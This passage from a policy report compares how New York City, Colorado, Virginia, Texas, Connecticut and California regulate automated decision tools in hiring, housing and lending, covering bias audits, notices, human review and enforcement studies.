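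## How audits, notices and human review have worked in practice

Colorado has not enforced either of its laws, but other governments have had similar rules for years, and researchers have tested how well some of them work. The closest match for the warehouse example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits and notices for some hiring software.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer is responsible for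 these duties, not the software vendor, though a vendor can arrange an audit of its own tool.

The audit consists mostly of calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths guideline for each sex and racial group, and reports it as the "impact ratio". For the women in the warehouse example, it would be 0.6. The employer would have to publish that figure, though neither Colorado law requires publication. Local Law 144 requires no action after a bad result, so the employer could keep using the tool, but ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

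The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors

New York's law has a much narrower trigger than Colorado's 2026 Act. Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on experience, 35% on an interview and 25% on a computed score. Colorado's Act would probably apply, but New York's law would not, even though the score could easily determine which of two close candidates is chosen.

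### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might.

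The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Some companies in the sample had no openings in New York at the time, but the rates were hardly higher among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

The documents were hard to find, even for people trained to look for them. Some employers put them in a website's footer and others in a list of frequently asked questions, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not apply to its tool.

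### What a missing notice can prove

The study does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no notice on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight to trigger the law. It may have emailed its notice to applicants, which the law allows and which the students could not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. Or it may have broken the law by skipping the audit, or by paying for one and hiding the result. These cases look the same from the outside, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not tell how many had failed to.

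The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law had at least changed that company's practice.

A missing notice gives an applicant a reason to ask questions, but it proves little without evidence of whether the employer used a tool and how much weight it gave the output. A vendor's customer list might show that the employer used the tool, but finding out how much weight it gave the output usually requires the employer's internal records.

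Colorado will have the same problem. A rejected applicant who receives no explanation will not know whether the company used no software, used it only in a minor way, or ignored the law. The 2026 Act's record-keeping duty may not resolve this, because it applies only to deployers, which by definition use covered ADMT.

### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8, the four-fifths guideline, but employers had a good reason to publish only favorable results. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the guideline. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A large employer could well prefer risking that fine to publishing an unfavorable audit that rejected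 applicants could use as evidence against it.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, for each sex, racial group and combination, and a single low ratio puts it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

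Even the good ratios may be wrong, because applicants often leave questions about race and sex blank. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.9. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the real ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, and found 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

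The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the warehouse company's applicants were combined with those of other employers, where the same tool forwarded 1,250 of 5,000 men and 1,200 of 5,000 women. The combined rates would be 25% for men and about 23% for women, and the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.93. The warehouse company could publish that figure as its own audit. Employers may also combine data from different kinds of jobs. A Stanford study found that tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

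Combining data helps when each employer has too few applicants to tell bias from chance, as in the example of the 50 small companies. The sensible rule would be to publish the combined figures, along with the employer's own when it has enough applicants.

When an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standard for it. Some auditors used randomly generated scores. Such an audit is close to worthless because random scores don't reflect how the tool treats real applicants.

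Most of these faults are in New York's rules rather than in the idea of an audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommended that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and a standard format. That would make it harder for employers to quietly replace an old audit with a better one, though an employer could still claim that its tool was not covered.

### How the city enforced the law

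The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". When auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the failures they describe match DLA Piper's account.

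The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the city's review of 32 companies. The city had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential ones, including doubts about the data and about whether the companies' auditors were independent. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were among those most visibly trying to comply, and the review gave no information about employers that had published nothing.

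The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. This is unsurprising, because its guidance says a complaint should include the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice will seldom know the tool's name, or even that a tool was used, so the complaint system worked worst against the employers that had told applicants the least.

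Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because it had hardly looked for violations. The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations on its own, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had already found.

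The city may have changed its approach since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. If enforcement improves under the same statute, much of the early failure was due to how the city enforced the law rather than how the council wrote it.

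### Explanations and corrections in credit

Colorado's disclosures after a refusal resemble those in US credit-reporting law, which dates from the 1970s, so researchers have had time to study how well corrections work. Disputes often succeed when people make them. In a study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five had at least one report changed after disputing it. About one in 20 had errors serious enough that they could have been paying more for a loan or insurance.

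This is good evidence for a right to correct data, since wrong records are common and many can be fixed, but weaker evidence that notices will lead people to correct them. A researcher sat down with each participant, while a rejected tenant in Colorado gets a letter, perhaps a month later, and has to find and correct any errors alone. But people who have just been refused may be more likely than average to have an error in their file, and they have more reason to look for it. The study did not test which effect is larger.

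### Whether people override a biased tool

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires a trained person who does not default to the system's output. Two recent experiments suggest this is hard to achieve.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. The résumés were similar in quality, but the names and memberships on them suggested each candidate's race. Participants who had no AI recommendation, or one that favored no group, chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the AI favored one race, participants chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed the AI even though they thought its advice was poor or unimportant.

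Participants could see the résumés, but that was not enough to protect them from the tool's bias. They were not professional recruiters, who might be more careful because they have reputations to protect.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's research center, reports an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants, who worked in personnel or banking, made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

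Neither experiment tested the situation in Colorado, where a person reconsiders a refusal at the applicant's request. The request might make the reviewer more skeptical of the score, especially if the applicant explains what went wrong. It might also make the reviewer defend a colleague's decision. But both experiments suggest that a person in the process does little to stop discrimination if they see the recommendation and have no particular reason to doubt it. Colorado's Attorney General could reduce the problem cheaply by requiring reviewers to read the application and write down a provisional view before they see the score.

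### What organizations do with impact assessments

The 2024 Act's impact assessments never came into use, but US federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments since the E-Government Act of 2002. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two agencies applied this law when they planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department wrote a very brief assessment of its new passports. The Department of Homeland Security took the privacy risks of its border program much more seriously, which Bamberger and Mulligan attributed largely to its privacy office, whose expert staff had some independence.

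The experience of these two government agencies suggests what might have happened in Colorado, although the sample is small and assessing privacy is different from testing for discrimination. A bank with its own statisticians could have produced a useful study of its lending model, while a retailer with none might have copied the vendor's marketing material into a form. The 2024 Act would have allowed this, because it required a deployer to describe only the metrics it used, and a deployer could have used none.

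### Who has to act, and the budget for checking

Colorado's 2026 Act relies heavily on the affected person, because nobody corrects a record or reviews a refusal unless that person receives the disclosure, understands it and asks. People who are busy looking for another job or apartment will often not ask, and those who do can only fix their own case.

The main advantage of audits and impact assessments over notices is that they can help people who never complain. But they rely on the company to recognize that the law covers its software, test it properly and report bad results. New York's experience suggests that many companies won't do this if publishing a bad result would hurt them more than hiding it. Requiring companies to send results to a regulator would be better than requiring them to post results on a website, provided the regulator reads them.

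Colorado has budgeted very little staff time for checking company records. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 16 hours a week. If checking one company's records took 20 hours, the post would cover roughly 40 companies a year across hiring, housing, lending and the law's other areas. The office also has to finish the rules in that time. It can use its existing consumer-protection staff, but they already have other work.

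Colorado's Attorney General has one advantage over New York City, whose Local Law 144 puts no duties on vendors. Colorado's developers must keep records of the documentation they give to deployers. An investigator could use one developer's records to see which landlords or employers had received a product intended for consequential decisions, then ask those companies for the notices they had sent. This would find violations much faster than waiting for complaints from people who may not know that software was involved.

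## Similar bills in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Three other states considered high-risk AI laws like Colorado's, but none enacted one. Virginia's legislature passed one in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. A Texas legislator filed a similar bill in December 2024 and replaced it with a much lighter one within three months. Connecticut's 2024 bill had been the main model for Colorado's law. The AI law Connecticut enacted in May 2026 requires employers to tell applicants about hiring software but does not require them to test it.

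### What Virginia's bill required

Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic state delegate and former technology lawyer, sponsored House Bill 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). Virginia's legislature passed it on 20 February 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The bill had the same main parts as Colorado's 2024 Act. It would have given developers and deployers a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and required developers to document their systems and deployers to run a risk-management program and complete impact assessments. It would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

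The bill was stricter than Colorado's law in a few respects. A deployer had to finish the impact assessment before first using a system, while Colorado set no such deadline. The deployer also had to analyze in the assessment whether the system was valid and reliable, and keep the raw data behind the assessment for at least three years after it stopped using the system.

But Virginia's bill covered far fewer systems than Colorado's 2024 Act, which applied when an AI output assisted in a decision and could alter it. Virginia's bill also required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that no human had reviewed it or given it meaningful consideration. The hiring tool in the earlier warehouse example would have met this test because it rejected 790 applicants without anyone opening their applications. If a recruiter had read every application with the tool's score beside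 it, the bill probably would not have covered the tool, even if the recruiter nearly always followed the score.

The system also had to be "specifically intended" for such decisions, so the bill probably didn't cover a landlord who asked a general chatbot to choose a tenant. The bill included all four of the EU's exceptions for minor tasks, but not the EU's rule that these exceptions never apply to systems that profile people. An employer could have argued that ranking applicants was only a "preparatory task" for the recruiter's assessment.

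The bill would have had little practical effect on some of the decisions it listed. It covered parole, pardons and marital status, but its definition of a "person" excluded governments, which make those decisions. It also listed access to employment, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". A court would probably have tried to give the word "employment" some effect, but employers could have argued that job applicants had no rights under the bill.

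Even if the 790 rejected applicants counted as consumers, they would have received no explanation or appeal. Virginia's bill required these only when a decision used personal data beyond what the person had provided directly, and the warehouse tool scored only the applications. This limit makes some sense for correcting data, since applicants usually know what they wrote, but little for an appeal, because the women in the example needed to challenge how the tool treated accurate information.

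Virginia's bill also set lower penalties than Colorado's 2024 Act. A landlord that failed to notify 300 applicants could have owed up to $300,000 if a court counted each applicant separately, or $3 million if the violation was willful. Under Colorado's Act the maximum was $6 million, whether or not the violation was willful. Virginia's Attorney General could also have given a company 45 days to fix a violation first. Unlike Colorado's Act, the bill would not have required companies to report discrimination they discovered to the Attorney General.

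### Why Governor Youngkin vetoed it

Glenn Youngkin, Virginia's Republican governor, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. His main reasons in *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) were that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and the use of data, that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-changing industry, and that it would hurt job creation and investment, especially at small firms and startups without legal departments.

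The strongest objection to Virginia's bill concerned small firms. Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, the bill did not exempt small deployers from the most expensive duties. A letting agency with 12 employees that used software to reject tenants automatically would have needed a full risk program and an impact assessment. Legislators could have fixed this by copying Colorado's exemption, and the objection did not justify dropping the duties for large landlords.

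In a letter to Youngkin on 19 February, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also argued that states should rely on existing laws and add new ones only where those fell short. But laws against discrimination mostly apply after the harm, and they don't generally require companies to check their software beforehand. Youngkin did not explain which existing law would require such checks.

Maldonado replied that the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care and other areas, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). That claim was too strong, because the bill required reasonable care and exempted many systems. She argued more persuasively by pointing to social media as an example of what happens when legislators fail to keep up with technology. She had also offered to keep improving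 the bill before it took effect.

Some consumer advocates did not regret the veto. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill "almost meaningless in practice" because of its loopholes. This criticism is fair for tools that assist a human decision-maker but overstated for fully automated rejections, which the bill covered. Maldonado had narrowed the bill to satisfy business groups, but she lost the support of some consumer groups and the governor still vetoed it.

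An override requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers and was never likely, because the bill had passed along party lines. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP, 2025).

Virginia elected a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, that November, but Maldonado did not plan to bring back the whole bill. She told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that her next version would cover only health care, partly because of federal threats against state AI laws. She also said too few people were skilled enough to audit AI systems. In February 2026, the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that Spanberger's office was working with sponsors to account for federal actions that put broadband funding at risk.

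### Texas's first bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, filed House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, on 23 December 2024. The bill required developers, deployers and distributors of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, described the bill as modeled on the EU AI Act. That description was largely accurate, more so than when it is applied to Colorado's law.

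Capriglione's bill banned several practices, including social scoring and some manipulation, much as Article 5 of the EU Act does. It required companies to withdraw or recall systems that broke the rules. It also gave people "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role and the main elements of the decision, in almost the same words as the EU's Article 86.

The rest of the bill was closer to Colorado's approach. Deployers had to complete impact assessments every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Developers had to give each deployer a "High-Risk Report" on the system's limitations, training data, discrimination risks and measured performance. Deployers also had to report discrimination to the state and, unlike in Colorado, tell the consumers it affected. The warehouse company would have had to tell the 340 rejected women if it had found that its tool unlawfully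 discriminated and if job applicants counted as consumers.

However, the Texas bill applied only when the AI output weighed more heavily than any other factor, a test similar to the one in New York City's hiring law. It also exempted all small businesses under the federal definition, which can include companies with hundreds of employees. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) described heavy compliance obligations, which was true for the companies the bill covered.

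Capriglione had already softened the bill before filing it. An earlier draft defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact", while the filed bill referred only to unlawful discrimination. The filed bill probably still covered some unequal effects, since federal law treats some of them as unlawful discrimination. He had also replaced individuals' right to sue with a right to appeal to the deployer, according to TCJL, a Texas business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits.

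### What was left in House Bill 149

Capriglione replaced his first bill with House Bill 149, which he introduced on 14 March 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Pluribus News reported that he had abandoned the Colorado framework for a bill mainly about the state government's own use of AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

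The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* kept the first bill's title but has no high-risk category. Capriglione had dropped the duty of care, the developer reports, the impact assessments, the risk policies and the right to an explanation. Pluribus News reported that the March version banned discrimination based on political viewpoint, but that ban is not in the final text.

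The remaining provisions mostly ban specific purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Nobody may build one with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring or some kinds of biometric identification. Government agencies and health-care providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI, but private employers, landlords and lenders generally don't have to.

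One sentence in the new law seems to be a leftover. It creates a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care.

After receiving a complaint, the Texas Attorney General can demand information about a system's purpose, data, known limitations and any performance metrics. The first bill would have made companies write down this information, among other things, in advance. But a company that never measured its system's performance has no metrics to hand over, and an applicant who was never told about the software is unlikely to complain. Texas therefore relies on complaints, an approach that worked badly in New York City, without notifying most of the people who might complain.

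The official explanation of the Texas bill does not fit its contents very well. The Legislature's statement of intent mentions testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions", but the bill's ban on intentional discrimination does not address inadvertent bias.

Abbott's signing statement, filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), dealt mostly with Congress, which was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Abbott signed because it was unclear what federal law would eventually require, and he told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress blocked such laws.

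### Why an intent test catches less

Suppose three companies used the warehouse tool, with its penalty for gaps in employment, and got the same results:

- At the first, nobody has noticed the gap between men and women.
- At the second, a manager has seen the figures and keeps using the tool because it saves time.
- At the third, a manager asked for the penalty in order to hire fewer mothers.

A disparate-impact test could cover all three, unless the company showed that the penalty was job-related and necessary. An intent test clearly covers only the third. Even the manager who knows about the gap may not have the required intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that intentional discrimination means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely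 "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but Texas courts could well read the new law the same way.

Intent is also harder to prove than a disparate impact, which is easy to calculate. Proving intent usually requires an email, a witness or an instruction to the developer. Under the Texas law, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent, so the figures could support such evidence but not replace it.

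An intent test has two advantages. Companies usually know what they intend, so they can tell whether they are breaking the law without statistical analysis. The test also gives them no reason to adjust scores by race or sex to even out the results, which was the US government's main concern in the xAI case. But companies have little reason under this test to look for unintended bias, the kind software is most likely to produce.

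The Texas law rules out disparate impact claims only "under the Act", as Ackie, Flores and colleagues at Littler (2025) note in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*. Women rejected for a job could still sue under federal employment law. Fisher Phillips pointed out that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, so this part of the law added little except a new way for the Attorney General to enforce the existing ban. That power is limited, because a company can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days of the Attorney General's notice.

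### Connecticut's second failure

James Maroney, whose 2024 bill had died under a veto threat from Governor Ned Lamont, introduced another Senate Bill 2 in 2025. Pluribus News listed it among that year's algorithmic discrimination bills and reported in March that it too might be vetoed. The state Senate passed an amended version in May, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended in June. Much as in 2024, the bill had the votes in one chamber of a Democratic legislature, but House leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill that a Democratic governor might reject.

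### The act that Connecticut passed in 2026

Maroney's next attempt, Senate Bill 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026 and held a public ceremony on 2 June.

The law firm Davis Polk called Connecticut's law the most comprehensive state AI law to date and compared it to about six ordinary bills combined, in *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026). That description fits the law's range of subjects, but its rules on automated decisions, the subject of the earlier bills, cover only employment. The law drops the duty of care, the risk program and the yearly impact assessments that the state Senate had approved for private companies in 2024, as well as the rights to an explanation, correction and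 appeal.

These duties had probably disappeared before the bill reached the Senate floor. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) does not include them in its list of what the main Senate amendment removed. The amendment removed a safe harbor program and the original rules on synthetic content. It also added a requirement that state agencies complete impact assessments for AI systems they acquire, which Connecticut does not require of private employers.

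The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires employers to notify applicants and workers in writing before using an automated tool in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The notice must name the tool, explain its purpose, and state what types of personal data it uses, where the data came from and how the tool will assess them. Employers must also disclose when someone is interacting with such a tool, unless this is obvious.

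| | Connecticut's 2026 act | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment | Employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential government services |
| How much the output must matter | It "meaningfully alters the outcome" | It is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Before the decision | Written notice to each person, with details of the tool and data | General notice, which the company can post publicly |
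| After a refusal | No further duty | Explanation of the tool's role, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Cure period | 60 days, at the Attorney General's discretion, for violations up to 31 December 2027 | 60 days if the Attorney General thinks a cure is possible, until 1 January 2030 |
| Start of the duties | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Connecticut's test for coverage may matter less in practice than it first appears. It looks strict because a score that merely confirms a rejection does not alter the outcome. But employers must give notice before the decision, when they cannot yet know whether the score will change anything, so a cautious employer would notify everyone.

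In the warehouse example, all 1,000 applicants would learn the tool's name and roughly how it would use their employment history. If the notice mentioned employment gaps, a woman could explain hers in the application. But the company could withhold trade secrets, and after a rejection she could not demand a reason or a human review. Under Colorado's law, she would learn less at the start but have more options afterwards, which is probably better for someone the tool has treated unfairly.

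Connecticut did add one incentive to test for bias. Since 1 October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by blaming the tool, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider any anti-bias testing, its results, and how the employer responded. A recent test would help an employer that fixed the problem it found. It would probably hurt one that found the 0.6 ratio and did nothing, so some employers may still prefer not to test.

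### Chatbots, synthetic media and layoffs

The act's rules on chatbots are more demanding than its rules on hiring. From 1 January 2027, the operator of an AI companion, a chatbot that can sustain a relationship with its user, must have a way to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refer the user to help. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must remind adults at least every three hours, and minors every hour, that it is not a person, unless a notice stays on screen throughout. Operators must also take measures to prevent chatbots from having sexual or romantic conversations with minors, encouraging them to harm themselves, or using tricks such as feigning loneliness when they try to leave.

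The Office of Legislative Research says certain providers with more than a million monthly users would have to embed metadata that is difficult to remove in synthetic media. This metadata is information stored inside the file that can help show where a picture or recording came from.

From 1 October 2026, according to the National Law Review, employers that have to give official notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must disclose whether it is related to their use of AI or another technological change. The duty does not restrict layoffs, but it should give the state some data on whether AI is causing them, which people now argue about mostly from anecdotes. Employers may disagree about what counts as "related", for instance when a company buys AI tools and loses a large customer in the same year.

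Lamont said the act "strikes a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). Maroney said it "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process". That overstates the protection a notice provides, because an employer can comply fully and keep using a biased tool until someone sues.

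### Which state moved first

In Texas, Capriglione gave up the high-risk model on 14 March 2025, and Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill based on that model ten days later. Colorado's legislators did not introduce their failed repair bill until 28 April, and the working group released its proposal in March 2026, so Colorado's rewrite cannot have caused the change in either state. Doubts in Colorado about the 2024 Act could have played some part, since Governor Polis had criticized it from the day he signed it, but Youngkin's veto message does not mention Colorado.

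Shared pressures are a more likely explanation. Business groups made similar arguments in all these states, and Pluribus News reported that the Trump administration's warnings about excessive regulation had encouraged opponents. At the time, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology disputed that opinion was shifting and blamed short sessions and budget crises for the bills that failed in 2025. Those causes may explain the failures in some states, but not in Virginia, where the legislature passed the bill and the governor objected to its substance.

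Virginia, Texas and Connecticut may even have influenced Colorado. When Polis convened his working group in October 2025, he wrote that Colorado should not "go it alone", and by then all three states had declined to join it.

It is less clear whether Colorado influenced Connecticut's 2026 act. Connecticut's House approved the bill on 1 May, the day Colorado's senators introduced theirs, so it did not copy Colorado's enacted law. But the Colorado working group's draft had been public since 17 March, and the two texts are very similar in places. Both define the technology as something that processes personal data and "uses computation", and both limit developers' duties to products marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed for the covered decisions. The drafters probably borrowed from each other or from a common source, as they had in 2024. That could explain some of Connecticut's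 wording, but Lamont had opposed the high-risk version in two sessions before Colorado's working group first met.

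## California's rules and the narrower laws states now pass

The phrase "uses computation" in Colorado's March proposal and Connecticut's 2026 act probably comes from California. It appears in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), published more than a year before either text.

California's final rules give people rights over automated decisions from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's 2026 Act takes effect. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) described Colorado's bill as a move from a regime aligned with the EU AI Act to one similar to California's. The two states' laws are similar on notices and individual rights, but California's rules, unlike the 2026 Act, also require companies to assess risky systems before using them.

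### Decisions without human involvement

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a system counts as ADMT only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. This means that the company uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
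- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

The hiring tool in the warehouse example would meet this definition because it rejected 790 applicants without anyone opening their applications. If a trained recruiter had studied every application alongside its score and could have overruled the tool, California's rules on automated decisions would not have applied. Colorado's Act probably would have applied, since the scores could still have materially influenced the results. A recruiter who only glanced at each application would not count as involved under California's rules, though the agency might have trouble proving how closely anyone read them.

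The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, which would have included many scores that a person reads before deciding. The agency removed this provision in 2025, after public comments. It also deleted the definition of artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would call their systems AI to escape the rules, and the agency replied that the rules apply to any automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) used for a significant decision, including technology that uses AI.

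California's test is flawed because a person can meet all three conditions and still follow the tool almost every time, as most participants did in the experiment with biased hiring recommendations. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review has similar conditions, but it applies to a review that a rejected applicant can request, while a California company that has a person do this work before deciding is exempt from the state's rules on automated decisions.

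### Which companies and decisions California covers

California's privacy law applies to for-profit companies that meet at least one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as annual revenue of about $28 million, personal data from at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A letting agency with 12 employees would usually meet none of them, whereas Colorado's Act has no size threshold. California's law also exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law, so many loan decisions fall outside the rules even though the rules list lending.

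California's rules cover "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They leave out insurance and government benefits, which Colorado includes. They also apply only when a decision results in someone getting or being refused something in the five covered areas, whereas Colorado's Act can apply when a company offers terms bad enough to limit access.

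California defines employment decisions unusually broadly, including setting pay and assigning work to existing staff. A company whose software assigns delivery routes to its drivers without human involvement could therefore have to notify them. Under Colorado's Act, assigning those routes might count as routine scheduling.

### Notice, opt-out and appeal

A company must give people a prominent notice before or when it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must state the specific decision, the categories of data that affect the output, the type of output, and how the company uses that output. In the warehouse example, applicants would learn that software scores their employment history and that nobody reads low-scoring applications. Colorado's Act would let the company post a general notice that it uses such technology.

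The company must also let people opt out of the automated decision, unless an exception applies. One exception covers companies that let applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision and must consider any information the applicant provides. Unlike in Colorado, a company relying on this exception cannot refuse an appeal as commercially unreasonable.

Employers and schools may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for hiring and admissions decisions if they use the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in the program. The tool must also work for that purpose and "not unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics". An employer that relies on this exception has to say so in its notice.

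The exception gives employers a good reason to test their tools for bias. The rules do not expressly require a test, but an employer that has not done one can only guess whether it qualifies. If the warehouse company relied on the exception and its penalty for employment gaps turned out to be unlawful, the company would have wrongly denied 1,000 people an opt-out or appeal. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before any adjustment for inflation. If the agency counted each applicant as a separate violation, the company could owe $2.5 million even if the violations were unintentional.

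After a decision, people in California can ask how the system processed their data and how the company used the result. The answer must be detailed enough for them to understand how the system produced its output about them. A rejected woman might therefore learn that a three-year break had lowered her score, a detail that Colorado's Act does not guarantee. But she has to ask, while Colorado companies must send their shorter explanation to everyone they refuse. California companies can also withhold trade secrets, and they do not have to show how women's scores compare with men's.

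| | California's rules | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | For-profit, above a revenue or data threshold | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Systems | Those used to decide without human involvement | Those whose output materially influences a decision |
| Before the decision | Detailed notice | General notice, which can be public |
| Explanation | On request, covering how the system produced its output | Sent after an adverse outcome, covering the system's role |
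| Human reconsideration | An appeal or an opt-out, with exceptions for many hiring tools | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Risk assessment before use | Required | Not required |
| Enforcement | Privacy agency and Attorney General | Attorney General |

### The assessments California kept

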